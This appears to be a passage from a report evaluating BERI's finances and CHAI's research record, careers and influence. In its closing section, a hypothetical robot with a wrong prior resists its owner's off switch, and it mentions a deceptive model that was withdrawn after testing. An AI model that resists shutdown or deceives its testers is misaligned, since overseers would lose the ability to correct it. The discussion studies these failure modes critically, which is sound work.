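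Open Philanthropy separately gave $70,000 for a collection of questions that non-experts can't answer even with the internet. Researchers can use the questions to test whether an AI system leads people to the right answer or misleads them. BERI is well suited to handling small sums like these, since $10,000 a year hardly justifies the paperwork of a sponsored grant.

In October 2023 Open Philanthropy also gave BERI $70,000 to take on more collaborators the next year. According to Open Philanthropy, BERI selected these groups, so the funder delegated the choice of researchers as well as the purchasing.

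### BERI's finances

BERI spent $2.4 million in 2021, $7.0 million in 2023 and $7.6 million in 2024. Much of the increase came from MATS, which cost $3.7 million in 2023 and $3.2 million in 2024. Nearly half of the 2024 amount was a grant to MATS Research, a separate charity, so BERI's own spending on the programme was already falling. Excluding MATS, BERI spent about $4.3 million in 2024. Of that, $3.7 million went to its main university programme, 65 percent more than the year before.

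Income in 2024 was $5.8 million, which left a deficit of $1.8 million. The deficit is less serious than it looks because charities often record a grant when they receive it and spend it over several years, and BERI had a surplus of $3.4 million in 2022. Its reserves are more of a concern. It ended 2024 with $4.3 million, but donors had restricted $3.4 million of this to particular purposes. The remaining $891,000 would cover about six weeks at that year's rate of spending.

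BERI is a small organisation. Sawyer Bernath began running it in 2020, and its core staff grew from one full-time person to two only in 2023. The 2024 filing lists Elizabeth Cooper as the principal officer. BERI had 36 employees that year, but most of them presumably worked for particular groups or programmes. It also earned $673,250 from services, compared with nothing in 2022.

Tax filings don't show how much of the money came from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* reports $19.6 million in donations from 2020 to 2024, about two thirds of it from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That foundation hosts donor-advised funds, including one for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so donations under its name may come from several donors. Only $307,000 appears under Good Ventures' own name. CHAI also received other support through BERI, including $365,000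 from the Future of Life Institute in 2024.

### Whether BERI is worth having

The best evidence of BERI's usefulness is a survey it ran in January 2022. BERI asked 58 people it had worked with, at least one from each university collaboration, and 28 replied anonymously. On average, they said that 35 percent of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54 percent would have happened more slowly or taken more of their time. For the remaining 11 percent or so, BERI made little difference or made things worse. Only one respondent said BERI had slowed any projects down.

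These are impressive numbers, but the respondents were getting free help and had good reason to want more. People who found BERI useful were also probably more likely to reply. If BERI had made no project possible for the 30 who didn't answer, the 35 percent would fall to 17 percent, which would still be a good result for an organisation that mostly handles hiring and purchases. The averages also give a small purchase the same weight as a major experiment, and don't separate CHAI from other groups. The respondents' comments support the claim about speed more than any claim about better research. One described help with processes that were "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible", while another complained that BERI's advice was sometimes wrong.

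Using a separate organisation doesn't seem to cost much. BERI classed $413,157 as management costs in 2024, or 5.5 percent of its spending. That is well below the 10 percent overhead in the earlier example of a foundation grant, though it may be no cheaper than a gift to the university. The actual share is higher than 5.5 percent, because BERI counts much of its senior staff's pay as programme spending. Donors also have to fund BERI's core operations, which is why Open Philanthropy gave it $100,000 in general support in 2022.

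Oversight is a more serious worry. University rules on hiring and purchasing are slow partly because they are meant to prevent favouritism and waste. California law also requires Berkeley, as a public university, to answer requests for its records, but doesn't require this of a private charity like BERI. BERI's board has three voting members, and its chair, Critch, has long worked at CHAI. He takes no pay from BERI, and nothing in the tax filings suggests misuse, but the board is a weaker check than a purchasing office with no stake in the research.

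As safeguards, BERI has a conflict-of-interest policy, signs an agreement before paying out a grant and reviews a report on how the recipient used the money. Its *Transparency* page links to its tax filings, audited accounts and annual reports, although in July 2025 the latest annual report there was for 2023. The tax filings divide spending by programme and type of cost, but the 2024 figure of $3.7 million covers groups at seven universities, and the filing doesn't show how much went to CHAI.

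## Evidence of results: papers, careers and outside assessments

CHAI has published much more about its results than about its spending. Most of the figures are self-reported, coming from three progress reports by Russell and his staff.

Russell (2020) counted about 25 PhD students and a staff of five in the first report, *Progress Report*. The annual workshop had grown from 30 participants in 2017 to 50, 90 and then 150 in 2020, although CHAI held the 2020 workshop online, which made it much easier to attend. Just over half of the 2020 participants reported making significant changes to their work because of it. That would be at least 75 people if everyone answered, but Russell doesn't give the number of replies or describe the changes. CHAI chose participants on the recommendation of earlier ones, and most already had a strong interest in the risks of advanced AI, so the workshop probably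 redirected more existing safety researchers than it recruited new ones.

Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, covered the next 18 months, and Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, covered a year from May 2022.

| | Mid-2020 to end of 2021 (18 months) | May 2022 to April 2023 (12 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 54 | 32 |
| Completed PhDs | 6 | 4 |
| New graduate students | 8 | 2 |
| New postdocs | 1 | 3 |
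| New affiliated faculty | 8 | 4 |

The 32 papers are by student researchers, while the 54 are by CHAI researchers in general, so the apparent fall from 36 papers a year to 32 may not be real. The count of six PhDs should probably be five, because one of the six jobs listed, at Oregon State University, matches Karthika Mohan, who was a postdoc at CHAI and took her PhD at UCLA, according to CHAI's *Our People*. The headcount in the 2022 report is no use as evidence of growth, because Russell repeated the 2020 paragraph word for word, even though the report lists newcomers a few pages later.

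The intake of graduate students fell from about five a year to two, even though Open Philanthropy had renewed its grant in January 2021 partly so that CHAI could train more students. One year of such small numbers doesn't prove much, but a shortage of money is unlikely to explain the drop. According to a yearly comparison of AI safety charities written for donors, CHAI spent $2 million in 2019, $1.65 million in 2020 and $1.25 million in 2021, when the pandemic kept spending well below plan. The renewal alone averaged nearly twice the 2021 figure per year. By the end of 2021 CHAI had around $11 million in cash and pledges, enough for about six years at the rate of spending it planned for 2022.

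The 2019 figure also casts some doubt on the part of Open Philanthropy's 2016 forecast that concerned spending. If CHAI spent $2 million in 2019, it may well have been spending a little less in August 2018, when the forecast came due.

Figures for 2024 to 2026 are scarce. In August 2026 CHAI's website still carried the May 2023 report, and the centre appears to have published no totals since. Its staff page listed ten faculty, three staff and seven research fellows in September 2026, but some entries are very old, including one that describes a psychologist's July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming. In December 2026 CHAI was still announcing individual papers, several of them from 2024.

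### What the research found

CHAI's most striking experiments attacked other AI systems. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Adam Gleave, Michael Dennis and colleagues took agents that had learned to control simulated bodies and trained opponents to beat them. The opponents behaved almost at random, but the agents still lost to them, despite having looked robust in other tests. Three years later, Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to look for weaknesses in programs that play Go better than any human. The adversary won with a strategy that Russell called silly and thought no human would fall for.

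The Go result matters because superhuman play had seemed good evidence that a program understood the game. Any system that learns from data can do extremely well on average and still have a weakness that someone can find by searching for it, so good average results in testing don't rule one out. The result doesn't show that assistance games are the solution.

Other papers developed the founding idea more directly. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues, deals with a designer whose objective works in training but fails elsewhere. Suppose the designer scores a delivery robot's routes on maps that contain only pavement and grass, and the robot then comes to a pond. A robot that takes the scores literally has no penalty for ponds and may drive in. Under inverse reward design, the robot treats the scores as evidence of what the designer wanted on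 those maps. That leaves open how harmful ponds are, so a cautious robot goes round.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes another source of evidence about what people want. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a machine can learn something about their preferences before it has seen anyone act. For example, an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have taken care to walk around it. Such evidence gives a machine a reason to leave things as they are unless it knows better, without a separate rule against making changes.

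More recent work has tested deference in systems that learn. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Tu Trinh, Ben Plaut and colleagues studied agents that learn a goal that fits their training but is wrong in new situations. They examined whether such an agent could avoid the problem by asking for help when uncertain. According to CHAI's summary, asking for help mostly works, though the current methods have substantial weaknesses.

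This research is respectable, and some of it is clever, but it is far from a method for making a large commercial AI system safe. In 2020 Russell said the programme was only in its first phase, and he thought most of the field would keep the standard model until someone showed that the new one worked in practice.

Russell's books may have had more influence than the papers. His popular book *Human Compatible* (2019) had endorsements from three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. One of them, Judea Pearl, wrote that it had made him "a convert" to Russell's concerns. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) valued the book partly as proof that top scientists now took AI safety seriously, though endorsements are a form of advertising. The 2020 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, which almost 1,500 universities use, covers the risks of the standard model and most of the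 technical material from CHAI's main papers. This coverage is close to what Open Philanthropy meant by making the subject part of mainstream machine learning, although Russell was co-writing the textbook and had these concerns before he received the grant.

### Where the researchers went

| Researcher | Route into the work | Later post |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | Shankar Sastry's lab at Berkeley, then a collaboration with Anca Dragan | Assistant professor at Stanford |
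| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | PhD under Russell, Dragan and Pieter Abbeel | Assistant professor at MIT |
| Jaime Fisac | A course by Russell and Dragan in spring 2016, then CHAI's seminar | Assistant professor at Princeton |
| Rohin Shah | Switched from programming languages and joined CHAI in autumn 2017 | Research scientist at DeepMind |
| Adam Gleave | PhD at CHAI from 2017 to 2023 | Founder of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation |

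These are very good jobs, and the three professors can train their own students. Fisac and Hadfield-Menell both started in July 2021. As far as Russell knew, Hadfield-Menell was the first to get a faculty post at a major university with a job talk about misaligned AI and the new model. In September 2026 CHAI still listed Gleave as the founder of FAR.AI.

Among other graduates from the same years, Thanard Kurutach moved further from AI safety by joining Cruise, a self-driving car company, and Paria Rashidinejad stayed at Berkeley as a postdoc. Michael Dennis went to DeepMind, and Andrea Bajcsy became a professor at Carnegie Mellon.

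### How much the grants changed

The first assistance-game paper came out two months before the founding grant. Russell lists it under the conference that published it later that year, so it looks more like a product of the new centre than it was. Hadfield-Menell, its lead author, was already a student at Berkeley. Fisac's interest began with the spring 2016 course, so CHAI didn't first attract him either, though CHAI's seminar may have kept him involved.

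The alumni list is also generous. Russell included people with significant training from CHAI "or CHAI PIs", meaning its professors, who would have supervised students whether or not the centre existed. Sadigh is the clearest example. She came from another lab and finished her PhD in 2017, within about a year of CHAI's opening. By Russell's count, 33 of her 44 papers since July 2016 were on topics directly related to CHAI's goals. That shows a shared interest, which could have come from her collaboration with Dragan even without CHAI.

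Papers are also hard to credit to a single funder or institution. The Go paper has 11 authors, including Russell and Sergey Levine, whom Open Philanthropy had supported through separate grants. CHAI's list of results includes Andrew Critch's proof that two programs can cooperate by reading each other's code. That work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an independent research group in Berkeley, and Critch took it through peer review at CHAI. *The Off-Switch Game* also had several funders, and it would be counted several times if each of them counted the whole paper as its own result.

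Shah and Gleave are better evidence for the grants, since both arrived after the centre opened. Shah had been working on programming languages and might easily have stayed in that field. While at CHAI he also started the Alignment Newsletter, which by 2020 had more than 1,700 subscribers and had summarised almost 1,500 papers. Russell adds that Berkeley's admissions committee was seeing more applicants who mentioned CHAI. He gives no numbers, and several of CHAI's professors sat on the committee, but a named centre would be expected to have this kind of effect. Nobody knows how many of those applicants would have worked on AI safety anyway, at Berkeley or elsewhere.

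Better evidence would need a comparison group. CHAI could track the intern and student applicants it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected. Suppose that five years later 60 percent of the first group and 45 percent of the second were working on AI safety. CHAI's effect would be roughly 15 percentage points, whereas someone counting only successful alumni would credit it with all 60. The groups would have to be fairly large to distinguish a gap of that size from chance, so interns would be more useful to study than PhD students.

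Open Philanthropy could check whether professors devoted a larger share of their papers to safety after a grant than before, and compare the change with that of similar professors who got no money. Including unfunded professors is essential because interest in AI safety grew almost everywhere after 2016. Neither organisation appears to have published a comparison like this.

### What outsiders thought

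There are few formal endorsements, and most are old. Founders Pledge recommended CHAI as one of four organisations in a report on protecting the long-term future, dated January 2019 on the EA Forum, with an update in December 2020. The recommendation was not independent of Open Philanthropy's view.

The yearly charity comparison is more useful, since its author read a sample of each group's papers and compared its output with its budget. In both 2020 and 2021, the author thought CHAI was better than many other groups at engaging with mainstream academics, but that some of its research had little to do with risks to human survival. The 2020 edition also cited a count by Riedel and Deibel that ranked CHAI second for citations in technical AI safety from 2016 to 2020, though citation totals favour large groups such as CHAI.

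For 2021 the author gave to the Long-Term Future Fund and named BERI as the probable second choice, because many of the best research groups already had the money they needed. CHAI fits that description, since it already had six years of funding, so a donor could think highly of its work and still see little point in giving it more. The author warned readers of many conflicts of interest, which might involve any of the organisations compared.

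That series seems to have ended. Gavin's *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* calls it "late" and was not written mainly to direct donations. Open Philanthropy's own view would be more useful than any of these, because its staff could ask for budgets and talk to the researchers in private, but it appears never to have published a review of what its CHAI grants achieved.

### The problem of a wrong prior

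The main objection to the research programme is that the machine's uncertainty in the off-switch argument only helps if its starting beliefs (its prior) include the truth as a possibility.

The designers of a hypothetical household robot give it two hypotheses, that its owner wants a tidy house or that she wants a quiet one, and assign each a probability of one half. She actually cares most about privacy, which the designers left out, and she keeps closing doors. If each closed door is twice as likely when she wants quiet as when she wants tidiness, then after ten closed doors the odds are 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰ to 1) in favour of quiet, and the robot assigns a 99.9 percent probability to a false hypothesis. More such evidence raises that probability further. The probability of privacy stays at zero, because updating multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability, and privacy started at zero.

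When she reaches for the switch because the robot has followed her into the bathroom, the robot may conclude that she is mistaken, since it is making no noise. As in the off-switch game, a machine this confident will keep going if it sees even a small chance of human error.

CHAI has never hidden this limitation. Russell wrote in 2020 that a machine with a wrong prior could come to believe it knew human preferences perfectly and then resist being switched off. He claimed only that the off-switch paper had "taken a bite out of" the problem and had clarified which assumptions the argument needs. That is a fair defence of the paper as theory, but a weaker defence of the programme, which was meant to keep control of machines whose designers had got something wrong.

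The obvious remedy is a prior broad enough to leave nothing out. Russell's 2020 plans list this as an open question, along with whether a computer could use such a prior and whether safety and usefulness conflict. They probably do to some extent, because a robot that takes every imaginable preference seriously would need a great deal of evidence before doing even a simple task such as making tea.

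Even with a complete list of preferences, a robot would need an accurate model of how people's choices relate to what they want, and people are forgetful, inconsistent and sometimes wrong. CHAI's researchers have studied errors in both the list and the model, and Russell considers some such error more or less inevitable.

Changing preferences pose another difficulty. Russell pointed out that the first version of the theory assumes preferences are stable, which could leave a machine free to change what people want instead of giving it to them. Micah Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in recommender systems, looking for ways to estimate how much a system shifts its users' preferences and to penalise it for doing so.

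The rise of large language models has made the objection harder to answer. In an assistance game, the designer writes down the prior, so people can inspect it. Russell acknowledged in 2023 that a trained neural network works according to unknown principles. Without a way to identify such a network's assumptions about human preferences, nobody can check whether it meets the theorem's conditions.

Russell returned to the subject in October 2026, after OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," he said in an interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. His position is close to the one he started from, although the headline makes him sound as if he had given up. According to InternetUA's report on the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими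 інтересами неможливо* (2026), he called a machine that knows exactly what people want an unattainable goal, and regretted having used the term "value alignment" since 2014. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it running. On this view, the robot in the example fails because it stops being uncertain about what people want, which an assistance game was supposed to prevent.

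Russell criticised a suggestion from Anthropic's leadership to slow down AI development and called instead for governments to require certification of AI systems before release, as they do for passenger aircraft. Certification might well catch some systems that had learned something badly wrong, but examiners would have to search for failures as hard as the Go researchers did, because the Go programs had passed every ordinary test of skill.
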